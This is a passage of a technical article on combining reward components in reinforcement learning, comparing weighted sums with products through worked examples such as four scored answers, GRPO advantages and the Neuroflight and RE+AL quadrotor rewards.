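# Combining rewards in reinforcement learning: sums, products and the problem of negative signs

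## Reward components, totals and the ordering they should preserve

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical score, called the reward. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time.

Most tasks involve more than one aim. A robot arm that sorts parts should work fast and move smoothly, and a language model that answers questions should be correct and brief. Designers usually score each aim separately and then combine the scores, commonly by adding or multiplying them, into the one number on which the agent trains. The two methods reward different behaviour. Unlike addition, multiplication can rank a worse behaviour above a better one if scores can fall below zero.

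Each separate score is a component, and the total is the single number computed from the components. In additive composition, the total is a weighted sum of the components. In multiplicative composition, it is their product, or a root or weighted power of that product. Any number that is multiplied in a product is a factor.

### Policies, episodes and returns

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions: for each state, it gives the probability of each available action. Many tasks divide into episodes, which begin in a starting state and stop in a terminal one. A game of chess is an episode, and so is one trip through a maze. Rewards arrive step by step, and training aims at their accumulated sum, the return:

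$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. If γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded, the discounted sum of rewards is finite even in a task that never ends. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return.

Language models fit the same scheme. In *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) treat the prompt plus the text so far as the state, the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action, and the whole response as the episode. They set γ to 1 because a response always ends. A learned reward model or an automatic checker typically scores only the finished response, so the return is that one score, ignoring the penalty many systems add to keep the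 model close to its starting point.

### Why the components must become one number

A reward with several components is a vector. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) formalises this as a reward function that returns *d* numbers, one for each objective. A policy's value then also consists of *d* numbers and, although single values can always be compared, sets of values sometimes cannot. If policy P does better on speed and policy Q does better on smoothness, neither is better overall until somebody decides how much each objective matters.

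Without that decision, we can still compare policies by Pareto dominance. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. Dominance ranks only some pairs of policies, so it gives a partial ordering.

Standard algorithms cannot handle the open pairs. A value-based method picks the action with the highest estimated value, so it needs all values on a single scale. A policy-gradient method, the main kind used in language-model training, raises or lowers the probability of each action in proportion to one number for that action. The designer therefore must supply a scalarisation, a function *u* that turns the vector into one number. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) treats this function as part of the problem definition, which seems right because changing *u* changes the agent's task.

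Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, trained separate preference models to score a language model's responses on principles such as factuality, toxicity and conciseness. Each preference model learned from AI judgements of which of two responses better meets one principle. He then combined the scores using several scalarisation functions, including the weighted sum, the minimum, the median and the geometric mean (the *n*th root of the product of *n* scores).

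Some researchers object to fixing *u* in advance. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a reply to Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, argues that a scalar reward may not let an agent maximise its true utility, and that an agent with vector rewards can keep learning about goals it might have later. Hayes and colleagues make the more practical complaint that engineers guess a reward function, watch the resulting behaviour and adjust the numbers until the behaviour looks acceptable, though it may be far from the best available.

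One example is a wet clutch, where a controller must move a piston so that the clutch engages quickly and smoothly. A first study used one scalar reward and got acceptable results. A second study tried several utility functions with various settings and found some policies that were better than the original ones. This is decent evidence for choosing the combining rule carefully, but weaker evidence against using a single number at all, because each policy in the second study still came from some utility function.

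### Where in the calculation the combining happens

A designer can apply *u* at each time step and sum the results over the episode. This produces an ordinary scalar reward, so any standard algorithm can train on it, whatever form *u* takes. Alternatively, the designer can accumulate each component over the episode and apply *u* to the resulting returns. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two versions of this second approach. Applying *u* to each episode's returns and then averaging suits cases where every single outcome matters, while averaging the returns over many episodes before applying *u* suits cases where only the long-run average matters.

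A weighted sum gives the same answer whether the components are combined at each step, after each episode or after averaging over episodes, but a product can give different answers. If the two components are (1, 0) and then (0, 1) in a two-step episode with no discounting, multiplying at each step and adding the results gives 0 + 0 = 0. Adding up each component first gives (1, 1), and the product is 1. Similarly, if a policy earns (1, 0) in half of its episodes and (0, 1) in the other half, multiplying within each episode and then averaging gives 0, while multiplying the averages gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

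A non-linear *u* also creates a technical problem. Vamplew and colleagues point out that when *u* acts on accumulated returns, the returns stop being additive. This conflicts with the Bellman equation, the recursion that sets a state's value equal to the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Value-based methods rely on that recursion, so they may need to include a history of past rewards in the state. A language model that receives one set of scores per response largely avoids this problem because the episode ends at the step where it receives the scores.

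Multiplying reward components together differs from multiplying the rewards of successive time steps. Yao and Sun (2020) do the latter in *An exact solution in Markov decision process with multiplicative rewards*, replacing the usual sum over time with a product.

### Intended ordering and inversion

Every scalarisation yields a complete ranking of behaviours, but that ranking may not match the one the designer had in mind. The intended ordering is the designer's own ranking, from best to worst. An inversion occurs when the total ranks two behaviours in the opposite order. A tie occurs when the total gives equal scores to behaviours that the designer would distinguish. A tie is milder than an inversion because it gives training no push between the two behaviours, rather than a push in the wrong direction.

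Inversions can arise in two ways. In some cases, each behaviour is better on some components, and the total weighs them wrongly. Changing the weights may fix this. In other cases, one behaviour is at least as good on every component and better on some, yet has the lower total. No reasonable priorities could justify that ranking, so the fault lies in the combining rule or in the numbers it combines. This second kind of inversion cannot occur if the total rises whenever any component rises.

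At a minimum, a total reward should never score a worse behaviour above a better one. The intended ordering carries less information than a full utility function because it specifies which behaviour is better but not by how much. The size of the difference matters when outcomes are uncertain. For example, the ordering alone does not determine whether an agent should take a safe action that always gives a middling result or gamble between the best result and the worst.

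### Changes that leave a single reward's optimal policy alone

When there is only one reward, multiplying it by a positive constant never changes the optimal policy, because every return is scaled by the same factor and the ranking of policies stays the same. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists positive linear scaling among the transformations that preserve the set of optimal policies. The constant must be positive because multiplying by zero makes every policy equally good, and multiplying by a negative number reverses the ranking.

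Adding a constant to the reward needs more care. In a task that never ends, a bonus of *k* at every step raises the value of every state by *k* + γ*k* + γ²*k* + …, or *k*/(1 − γ). *Relative Value Learning* (2026) proves the equivalent result that adding (1 − γ)*c* to each reward raises all values by *c* and leaves the differences between action values unchanged.

In an episodic task, the guarantee holds only if the agent's behaviour cannot change the episode's length. Without discounting, a bonus of *k* per step adds *k* times the number of steps to the return, as the worked exercises in *RL Solutions Chap3* show, so longer episodes gain more. For example, if an agent in a maze receives 1 for escaping and −0.1 for every step, a three-step escape returns 0.7 and a ten-step escape returns 0. If 0.2 is added to every step, each step pays +0.1, so the three-step escape returns 1.3 and the ten-step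 escape returns 2. The agent now does better by wandering than by escaping quickly. Subtracting a constant from every step has the opposite effect and can favour ending the episode early.

Adding a constant exactly once per episode doesn't change the optimal policy, even if episodes vary in length. For example, adding 5 to the score of every finished response leaves a language model's optimal policy unchanged, but adding 5 per token would change it by favoring longer responses.

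Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that, besides making positive linear changes, a designer can add a "potential-based" term to each step's reward without changing which policies are optimal. The term is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any function of the state, s is the current state and s′ is the next one. When these terms are summed over an episode with discounting, the intermediate terms cancel and only a start term and an end term remain. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that, in tasks that end, the end term must also not depend on the agent's actions, and that setting Φ to zero in every terminal state ensures this.

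The constant bonus is the special case Φ = −*c* everywhere, which adds (1 − γ)*c* to the reward at each step. Over *T* steps, the discounted sum of these bonuses is *c*(1 − γ^*T*), which depends on *T*. If Φ is zero at the terminal state, the last step adds *c* instead, and the discounted sum is *c* for an episode of any length.

How freely rewards can be changed without altering the policy depends on how many distinct reward values there are. Course notes from Dublin City University describe an agent that receives one reward for a good event and a lower one otherwise, in a task without a fixed end. The pairs (10, 9) and (10, 0) lead to the same policy, as does any other pair that gives the good event the higher reward. With three or more values, preserving their order is no longer enough, because raising a middle reward can make it worthwhile to give up a top result for several middling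 ones.

All of this applies to the total reward, not to its components before they are combined. Doubling one component of a sum doubles its weight relative to the others. Adding *k* to the factor *x* in a product turns *xy* into *xy* + *ky*, and the extra term is not a constant because it varies with behaviour. Vamplew and colleagues similarly warn that potential-based terms may no longer be safe once a non-linear function is applied to the combined reward.

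### Advantages and GRPO

Many training methods do not use the return directly. They use the advantage, which is how much better an action or response scored than a baseline. In the standard definition the advantage of an action is the expected return after taking it minus the average return from the same state, so a positive advantage makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method for training language models to reason, estimates the baseline without a second network. As Shen and colleagues describe it, the method samples a group of responses to one prompt, scores each, subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the group's standard deviation:

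$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu_G}{\sigma_G}$$

Every token in response *i* then receives the same advantage. Standardising shifts the totals and rescales them by a positive factor, so it keeps the order of the responses within a group whose scores differ. The sign of the raw total has no direct effect. Two responses with totals of −3 and −2 receive advantages of −1 and +1, just as they would with totals of 2 and 3. GRPO also cannot repair an inversion, since a response that the total wrongly ranks first gets the largest advantage. Standardising each component separately before combining them has different effects.

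### Four answers

In this example for comparing the combining rules, a language model gives four answers to the same question. The designer cares first about correctness and then about brevity, and wants the answers ranked A, B, C, D from best to worst.

| Answer | Description | Correctness scored 1/0 | Correctness scored +1/−1 | Concision factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct, short | 1 | +1 | 1 |
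| B | correct, long | 1 | +1 | 0.5 |
| C | wrong, short | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| D | wrong, long | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |

The designer ranks C above D because they think a wrong answer should waste as little of the reader's time as possible. One could argue for the opposite order, since a long wrong answer at least shows its working.

Dominance determines most of the intended ordering. A is at least as good as every other answer on both components, and D is no better than any other answer on either. Dominance doesn't rank B against C, because B is better on correctness and C on concision. The designer's priorities put B first. A total that ranks C above B makes the wrong trade-off between the components. Ranking D above C is harder to justify, because the two answers are equally wrong and C is shorter.

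When correctness is the only thing being scored, the choice between 1/0 and +1/−1 is arbitrary. Doubling the 1/0 score and subtracting 1 gives the +1/−1 score, so the two differ only by a positive scale factor and a constant added once per response. GRPO removes both differences when it normalizes the scores. The four answers have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 under 1/0 scoring, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under +1/−1 scoring. Either way, A and B get advantages of +1, and C and D get −1. The choice of scale starts to matter when the total also includes concision.

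## Adding weighted rewards

In additive composition, the designer multiplies each component by a weight and adds up the results:

$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n$$

If component $r_i$ rises by some amount while the others stay the same, the total rises by $w_i$ times that amount, whatever the sign of $r_i$ or the size of the other components. With a weight of 2, raising a component from −3 to −2 adds 2 to the total, and so does raising it from 5 to 6. If all the weights are positive, a behaviour that dominates another always gets the higher total.

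This property is called strict monotonicity. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* presents it as a minimal requirement for a combining rule, on the grounds that more of one reward, other things being equal, should always be better. Many papers also require the weights to sum to 1, which does not affect the ranking.

The guarantee no longer holds if a weight has the wrong sign, which can happen by accident when the designer fits the weights to data. Williams fitted his with logistic regression on a dataset of human preferences. Only the sycophancy component got a negative weight, which he took to mean that the responses people preferred were more sycophantic than the ones they rejected. He notes that a designer can set that weight to zero or make it positive, which slightly reduces agreement with the dataset.

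### The four answers again

Suppose the total for the four answers is the +1/−1 correctness score plus 0.5 times the concision factor.

| Answer | Correctness | 0.5 × concision | Total | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct, short) | +1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | +1.12 |
| B (correct, long) | +1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | +0.87 |
| C (wrong, short) | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.87 |
| D (wrong, long) | −1 | 0.25 | −0.75 | −1.12 |

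The totals rank the answers in the intended order, even though two of them are negative. Being short adds 0.25 whether the answer is right or wrong, so A outscores B by the same margin as C outscores D.

The choice of 0.5 as the weight on concision affects only how B ranks against C. With a weight of *c*, B scores 1 + 0.5*c* and C scores −1 + *c*, so they tie at *c* = 4. Above that, a short wrong answer scores higher than a long correct one. No positive weight can put B above A or D above C.

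### Values add up as well

The weighted sum also carries over from single rewards to long-run values. For any fixed policy, the value of the total is

$$V = E\Big[\sum_k \gamma^k \sum_i w_i r_{i,k}\Big] = \sum_i w_i\, E\Big[\sum_k \gamma^k r_{i,k}\Big] = \sum_i w_i V_i$$

where $r_{i,k}$ is component *i* at step *k* and $V_i$ is the expected discounted return on component *i* alone. The middle step only changes the order of addition and moves the constant weights outside the expectation. This is why a weighted sum, unlike a product, gives the same answer at whatever stage the designer applies it.

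The formula also lets a designer train a separate value estimate for each reward component and add them up afterwards. In large problems the separate values may be easier to estimate than the combined one, and they are easier to interpret. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a robot that has broken a vase. If the robot has only a combined value, an engineer who asks why it did not swerve might learn only that swerving would have lowered the value by 3.451. Separate values could show that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of running into the family dog by 0.5%. The engineer can then judge whether the robot misestimated the risk or the designer misjudged its importance.

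Additivity also lets the agent ignore the rewards it has already received. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* describes a case where past rewards do matter, because the total is the smaller of two accumulated components. The agent reaches a state where one action gives (4, 4) and another gives (0, 5). If it already has (3, 3), it should take (4, 4) and finish with a minimum of 7 instead of 3. If it has (5, 0), it should take (0, 5) and finish with a minimum of 5 instead of 4. Under an equally weighted sum, (4, 4) is better in both cases, because 8 is more than 5.

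The formula applies to one policy at a time. The best achievable total is usually lower than the weighted sum of the best achievable components, because each component's best value may come from a different policy. If one action gives rewards of (3, 0) and the other gives (0, 3), the best value for each component is 3, but neither action gives a total of 6.

### A fixed exchange rate

The weights in a weighted sum set how much of one component makes up for a loss in another. If correctness has weight 1 and concision has weight 0.5, a gain of 1 on concision makes up for a loss of 0.5 on correctness. This rate of compensation stays the same however bad the weaker component already is.

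*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes an assistant that must book one of four flights for its owner, Alice. If a flight's total reward is minus its price, minus some dollar amount for each hour of travel, that amount determines which flight has the highest total.

| Price (dollars) | Duration (hours) | Wins if an hour is worth |
|---|---|---|
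| 1 | 9 | less than 0.25 dollars |
| 2 | 5 | 0.25 to 1.33 dollars |
| 6 | 2 | 1.33 to 3 dollars |
| 9 | 1 | more than 3 dollars |

The assistant has two conflicting rewards. Alice said she wanted the shortest flight, which suggests a reward of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour. That makes an hour worth 9 dollars and selects the one-hour flight. Her past bookings were mostly cheap, which suggests −9 per dollar and −1 per hour, and selects the nine-hour flight. Adding the two rewards gives −10 per dollar and −10 per hour. That makes an hour worth 1 dollar and selects the five-hour flight, which neither reward would have selected alone. This looks like a reasonable compromise, though Krasheninnikov and colleagues would rather the assistant asked Alice.

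The compromise looks less reasonable in a toy problem from the same paper. An agent starts in state s1 and must make one irreversible move, to s2, s3 or s4. Each state has three numerical features. One reward counts only the first feature and sends the agent to s2. The other counts only the second and sends it to s3. Their sum sends it to s4. Feature values of (3, 0, 1) for s2, (0, 3, 1) for s3 and (2, 2, 0) for s4 would produce this pattern, because s4 then scores 4 on the sum while s2 and s3 each score 3.

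Adding the rewards loses the third feature, which equals 1 in both s2 and s3 but 0 in s4. If the rewards are taken literally, this is not a mistake, because neither puts any weight on that feature. But Krasheninnikov and colleagues assume that each reward may be a flawed record of what somebody wants. In that case, the fact that both rewards lead to states with the third feature is evidence that it matters, and adding the rewards ignores this evidence. Their method looks for rewards that produce behaviour between the two original behaviours, so it would keep the feature.

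The toy case should worry a designer who has seen each reward component work well alone and assumes that the good side effects will remain when the components are added. It is a weak objection to adding rewards if the designer has written down every objective.

Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) make a more general complaint in *How to Train your Quadrotor*, a paper about a flying robot with four rotors. They argue that the basic problem with adding rewards is that an agent can neglect one objective entirely if it earns enough on the others.

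Whether this is a defect depends on the task. If the components are goods with market prices, a fixed exchange rate is exactly right, because money from one good can make up for a shortfall of another. It is wrong for a drone that must both respond to its pilot and avoid burning out its motors, because no amount of responsiveness makes up for a burned-out motor.

### Policies that no weights can select

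A policy that maximises a positively weighted sum of rewards is never dominated, since any policy that dominated it would have a higher total. But some undominated policies do not maximise the weighted sum for any choice of weights, so a designer who wants one of them cannot get it by adjusting the weights.

The Pareto front contains every policy that no other policy dominates. In the multi-objective literature, the convex hull contains every policy that has the highest weighted sum for at least one set of positive weights. Every policy on the convex hull is on the Pareto front, but the front can also contain other policies.

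*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* illustrates the gap with a mine owner who can send equipment to one of three sites. The north site has only one mineral, the south site has only the other, and the middle site has some of both but less overall. The owner prefers the middle site because it partly satisfies two groups of clients. Suppose the sites yield the following amounts, and the weights on the two minerals are *w* and 1 − *w*.

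| Site | Yield | Weighted sum | *w* = 0.4 | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | (3, 0) | 3*w* | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| South | (0, 3) | 3(1 − *w*) | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Middle | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

No site dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. But the weighted sums for north and south always add up to 3, so at least one of them is 1.5 or more, and the middle site never has the highest sum. It would need to yield more than 1.5 of each mineral to have the highest sum. An owner who prefers it must be using a non-linear rule, perhaps without realising it.

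The example also shows why tuning weights by trial and error can be frustrating. Starting from 0.51, raising *w* to 0.99 changes nothing, but lowering it to 0.49 moves the equipment from the north site to the south site. Hayes and colleagues make the same point about a power plant, where doubling the reward for output may not double the output.

Mixing policies can partly overcome this limitation. If the owner can move the equipment, alternating between north and south yields an average of 1.5 of each mineral per trip, which beats the middle site on both. With discounting, alternation that starts in the north still dominates the middle site as long as γ is above 0.5. Flipping a coin once at the start to choose north or south also gives an expected 1.5 of each per trip. In general, a designer who accepts random mixtures can match or beat any policy on the Pareto front by mixing policies from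 the convex hull.

Such mixtures are unsuitable for some tasks. A doctor can't reasonably flip a coin to choose between an effective but harsh treatment and a mild but useless one, because each patient needs a tolerable balance of effectiveness and mildness. The same applies to a language model if each of its answers should be fairly correct and fairly brief.

### Units and tuning

A weight sets how much reward each unit of a component is worth, so changing the unit changes the component's influence unless the designer adjusts the weight. For example, recording speed in kilometres per hour instead of metres per second multiplies its influence by 3.6.

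This can easily reverse a ranking, as the four answers show. Suppose concision has a weight of 3. With correctness scored +1/−1, the long correct answer B gets 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 and the short wrong answer C gets −1 + 3 = 2. With correctness scored 1/0, B still gets 2.5 but C gets 0 + 3 = 3. The 1/0 scale halves the gap between right and wrong, so concision counts for twice as much relative to correctness, and B and C tie at a weight of 2 instead of 4. A designer can choose weights that provably keep the intended ordering, but only if the components' ranges are known.

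When rewards are added, their relative sizes can determine what the agent does, even if nobody intended the sizes to mean anything. In a simulated kitchen, Krasheninnikov and colleagues combined a reward of 1 for making toast with a reward for making cake that they varied from 0.01 to 0.7. They wanted the agent to make dough, which is useful for both, and then wait for more information. With the summed reward, it made toast every time. The two rewards came from sources with no common scale, but making toast would have been right if someone had chosen the numbers to reflect a considered preference for it.

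Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of changing a weight in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*. They trained two algorithms on four simulated control tasks, from swinging up a pole on a cart to making a humanoid walk. The total reward at each step was (1 − α) times the task reward plus α times the number of safety constraints satisfied. As α rose, the agents soon began to respect the constraints, but too high a value quickly ruined their performance on the task. Because the safety component is a count, adding constraints could increase its influence even if α stayed the same. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues advise reporting the return on each component separately, which seems sensible because the total alone would hide this trade-off.

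### The Neuroflight reward

Neuroflight, a system for training quadrotor flight controllers in simulation, had a reward with far larger differences in scale. The controller receives a target rotation speed and sets the power of four motors with commands meant to lie between 0 and 1. Mysore and colleagues describe the reward as the sum of five terms.

| What the term measured | Coefficient |
|---|---|
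| Largest change in any motor command since the last step | −100 |
| 1 minus the average motor command, counted only while the tracking error is below a threshold | +1,000 |
| Reduction in tracking error since the last step | +1 |
| Total amount by which motor commands exceed 1 | −1,000,000,000 |
| Number of motors set to 0 while the target rotation is not zero | −1,000,000,000 |

The weights imply extreme exchange rates between the terms. Exceeding one motor's limit by a millionth subtracts 1,000 from the reward, as much as the low-power bonus can add in a step. Switching off one motor for one step subtracts as much as that bonus could add in a million steps. The two largest penalties therefore function more like prohibitions than like objectives to trade against others. Changing a motor command by 0.1 subtracts only 10, which a 10-unit reduction in tracking error in the same step would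 offset.

The tracking term is even weaker than its coefficient suggests. It rewards the *change* in error, so without discounting, its sum over a flight is just the first error minus the last, as with potential-based terms. Most of the incentive to stay on target therefore probably came from the bonus of up to 1,000, which is available only near the target.

The trained controllers flew smoothly in simulation, but only one of dozens was controllable on the real drone. That one followed the pilot's commands well, with an average error of 5.19 degrees per second against 5.01 for a tuned conventional controller. But it drew 22.87 amps against the conventional controller's 8.07, and its motor signals oscillated at around 330 Hz, which overheated the motors. Mysore and colleagues, from the group that built Neuroflight, add that small changes to the neural network or the simulator could make training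 fail. They blame the reward, whose terms competed with one another and differed by several orders of magnitude.

Mysore and colleagues report that when Molchanov and colleagues varied the weights in their own additive quadrotor reward, some controllers flew stably while others visibly oscillated or never took off.

Still, the case against the Neuroflight sum is circumstantial. The smooth flight in simulation shows that the reward could produce the intended behaviour under the conditions it was tuned for. The reward also penalised changes in motor commands, but the controller had to limit those changes without having its previous command as an input. That alone might explain some of the jitter. When Mysore and colleagues replaced the sum with a product in their successor system, RE+AL, they also added the previous command to the inputs and made the training manoeuvres more realistic. We therefore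 can't tell from the improvement on the real drone how much of the trouble came from adding the rewards, the extreme coefficients or the missing input.

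## Multiplying rewards that are all positive

The RE+AL reward is a geometric mean, which is one of three closely related ways to multiply components:

$$R_{\text{product}} = r_1 r_2 \cdots r_n \qquad R_{\text{geometric}} = (r_1 r_2 \cdots r_n)^{1/n} \qquad R_{\text{weighted}} = r_1^{w_1} r_2^{w_2} \cdots r_n^{w_n}$$

The weighted product becomes the plain product when every weight is 1, and the geometric mean when every weight is 1/*n*. All three rules require components of zero or more, because a negative factor can reverse the ranking of behaviours.

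Designers usually scale each component to between 0 and 1 before multiplying. The product then tends to shrink as the number of components grows. Three components of 0.8 multiply to 0.512, and ten multiply to 0.107. The geometric mean is 0.8 in both cases.

For the four answers, multiplying the 1/0 correctness score by the concision factor gives these totals:

| Answer | Correctness | Concision | Product | GRPO advantage |
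|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct, short) | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1.51 |
| B (correct, long) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.30 |
| C (wrong, short) | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.90 |
| D (wrong, long) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.90 |

Here, being short raises the total only if the answer is correct. Both correct answers beat both wrong ones without any tuning, but C and D tie. Scoring a wrong answer 0.1 instead of 0 breaks the tie and gives A, B, C and D totals of 1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, which is the intended ordering. Weights can still change that ordering. If concision has an exponent of *w*, B scores 0.5^*w* while C stays at 0.1, so C overtakes B once *w* exceeds about 3.3.

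### The slope of a product

Unlike in a weighted sum, the effect of an extra unit of one component depends on the other components. If they stay fixed, the total is $r_i$ times a constant, so its slope is that constant:

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial r_i} = \prod_{j \neq i} r_j = \frac{R}{r_i}$$

The last form requires each $r_i$ to be positive. If a drone controller scores 0.9 on tracking, 0.9 on power use and 0.1 on smoothness, the product is 0.081.

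| Component | Score | Slope | Total if this score rises by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.090 |
| Power use | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.090 |
| Smoothness | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.162 |

Because the smoothness score is only 0.1, the product could not exceed 0.1 even with perfect tracking and power use, whereas the simple average of the three scores is 0.63. The product is also most sensitive to changes in smoothness, because its slope with respect to each score $r_i$ is $R/r_i$, which is largest for the smallest $r_i$. In a weighted product the slope is $w_i R / r_i$, so it is steepest for the component with the highest ratio of weight to score.

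A product gives much less guidance to an agent that is bad at several things. If tracking also falls to 0.1, the slope for smoothness drops from 0.81 to 0.09. If two components are zero, improving either one alone leaves the total at zero. This could slow the start of training, when the agent does almost everything badly.

The geometric mean partly solves this problem. If all three components are at 0.1, the combined reward's slope with respect to each one is 0.01 under the plain product but 1/3 under the geometric mean, the same as under a simple average. But if two components are exactly zero, the geometric mean is as flat as the product.

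These slopes affect most reinforcement learning agents only indirectly. A policy-gradient method tries actions and compares their total rewards without differentiating the reward, so a steep slope for smoothness helps only if the agent happens to try a smoother action.

### The product as a smooth AND

Mysore and colleagues justify their product with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can have any degree of truth from 0 to 1. Mathematicians call a version of AND for such degrees a t-norm. Its result must not depend on the order or grouping of the inputs and must never fall when an input rises, and combining any degree with 1 must leave that degree unchanged.

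The product meets these conditions. It also agrees with ordinary AND for inputs of 0 and 1, since it equals 1 only if every input is 1. The minimum and the Hamacher product, *xy*/(*x* + *y* − *xy*), are also t-norms. *Meta-World* (2019), a benchmark of robot-arm tasks, uses the Hamacher product in the rewards for its harder tasks.

| Two scores | Minimum | Product | Hamacher product | Geometric mean | Average |
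|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The minimum rises only when the weakest component improves, while the product rises when any component improves, provided the others are above zero. The product therefore never ranks a behaviour above one that dominates it, although the two can tie at zero.

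The geometric mean is not a t-norm, because it combines 1 and 0.25 into 0.5, where a t-norm would give 0.25. A single low component also reduces the geometric mean less than it reduces the product. If one component is 0.01 and the rest are 1, the product is 0.01 for any number of components, while the geometric mean is 0.22 with three components and 0.63 with ten.

An agent under multiplicative composition can offset poor performance on one objective by doing better on another, although Mysore and colleagues claim it cannot. The pairs (0.5, 0.5) and (0.25, 1) both have a product of 0.25, so doubling one component makes up for halving the other. Unlike in a weighted sum, the increase needed to offset a given drop grows as the weak component approaches zero. Compensation is no longer possible once the strong component reaches 1.

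A factor that stays at 1 also has no effect on the product. *Anchored Learning for On-the-Fly Adaptation* (El Mabsout, Mysore et al., 2023) describes a drone whose reward is a weighted sum of scores for power efficiency and nearness to a target. If nearly all its training data comes from hovering at the target, nearness is always close to 1, and the best policy on that data is to turn the motors off. Multiplying the scores instead would not help, because efficiency times 1 is efficiency, and the agent would still learn to turn the motors off.

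### Changing the units

Multiplying one component by a positive constant *c* multiplies every behaviour's total by *c* (or by $c^{w_i}$ in a weighted product), so the ranking of behaviours stays the same. This holds even after the totals are summed over an episode or averaged over random outcomes. The switch from metres per second to kilometres per hour, which distorts a weighted sum, only multiplies every product by 3.6.

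In a product of rewards, a multiplier in front of one component has no effect. This is convenient when nobody knows how the units of two components compare, but a designer who wants one component to matter more has to change its exponent.

The invariance does not cover shifts in the zero point. Suppose a designer scores tracking as 1 minus the ratio of the error to some limit. Errors of 30 and 60 degrees per second score 0.9 and 0.8 if the limit is 300, but 0.7 and 0.4 if it is 100. Doubling the error therefore reduces the total by 11% in the first case and 43% in the second, so the choice of limit implicitly weights the tracking term.

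### Products and sums of logarithms

Taking the logarithm of a weighted product gives a weighted sum:

$$\log\left(r_1^{w_1} \cdots r_n^{w_n}\right) = w_1 \log r_1 + \dots + w_n \log r_n$$

When every component is above zero, the logarithm of the product of the components equals the sum of their logarithms. The logarithm always rises with its input, so the product and the sum of logarithms rank any set of one-off outcomes known with certainty in the same order.

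The equivalence no longer holds once the agent adds the totals from several steps or averages them over random outcomes, because the logarithm of a sum is not the sum of the logarithms. Taking a root causes the same problem. Suppose an erratic policy scores (0.9, 0.9) on one step and (0.1, 0.1) on the next, while a steady policy scores (0.6, 0.6) on both.

| Rule applied at each step, then summed | Erratic | Steady | Higher total |
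|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 | Erratic |
| Geometric mean | 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | Steady |
| Sum of logarithms | −0.21 − 4.61 = −4.82 | −1.02 − 1.02 = −2.04 | Steady |

The three rules give the same ranking of single steps but different rankings of whole episodes. If a coin flip instead decides which of the erratic policy's two outcomes occurs, every expected total is half the figure in the table, and the rankings still differ. The choice between a product and its root therefore affects how much risk and unevenness the agent will accept.

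### Multiplying at each step or after averaging

Which policy scores higher can also depend on when the designer multiplies the rewards. For example, one agent might alternate between the reward pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1), while another earns (0.4, 0.4) at every step.

| Policy | Average of the per-step products | Product of the averages |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating | 0 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Steady | 0.16 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 |

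Multiplying at each step favours the steady policy, and multiplying the averages favours the alternating one. Which is right depends on the task. A drone must be responsive and smooth at the same moment, so it needs per-step multiplication. A robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for cleaning and for charging cannot do both at once, so a per-step product would give it zero reward however well it divided its time. It needs the product of averages.

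El Mabsout and colleagues multiply long-run values when they adapt a simulation-trained controller to a real drone. They use two critics, networks that estimate the expected return. One learns from real flights, and the other, the "anchor", keeps estimating performance in simulation. Training maximises the real-flight value times the anchor value raised to a chosen power. Multiplying rewards at each step would make no sense, because real and simulated flights do not share time steps.

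### How RE+AL builds its reward

Mysore and colleagues begin with three penalties for the quadrotor. The tracking penalty is the gap between the actual and target rotation rates, divided by 300 degrees per second. The smoothness penalty is the change in each motor's command since the last step. The thrust penalty is how far each motor command is from 0.34, the average level needed for stable hovering.

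Each penalty *p* then becomes a score between 0 and 1:

$$p^+ = \min(1, \max(0, 1 - p))$$

A penalty of 0 scores 1, and a penalty of 1 or more scores 0. The scores are combined by a slightly modified geometric mean:

$$g(r) = \left(\prod_{k=1}^{K} \min(1, r_k + \epsilon)\right)^{1/K}$$

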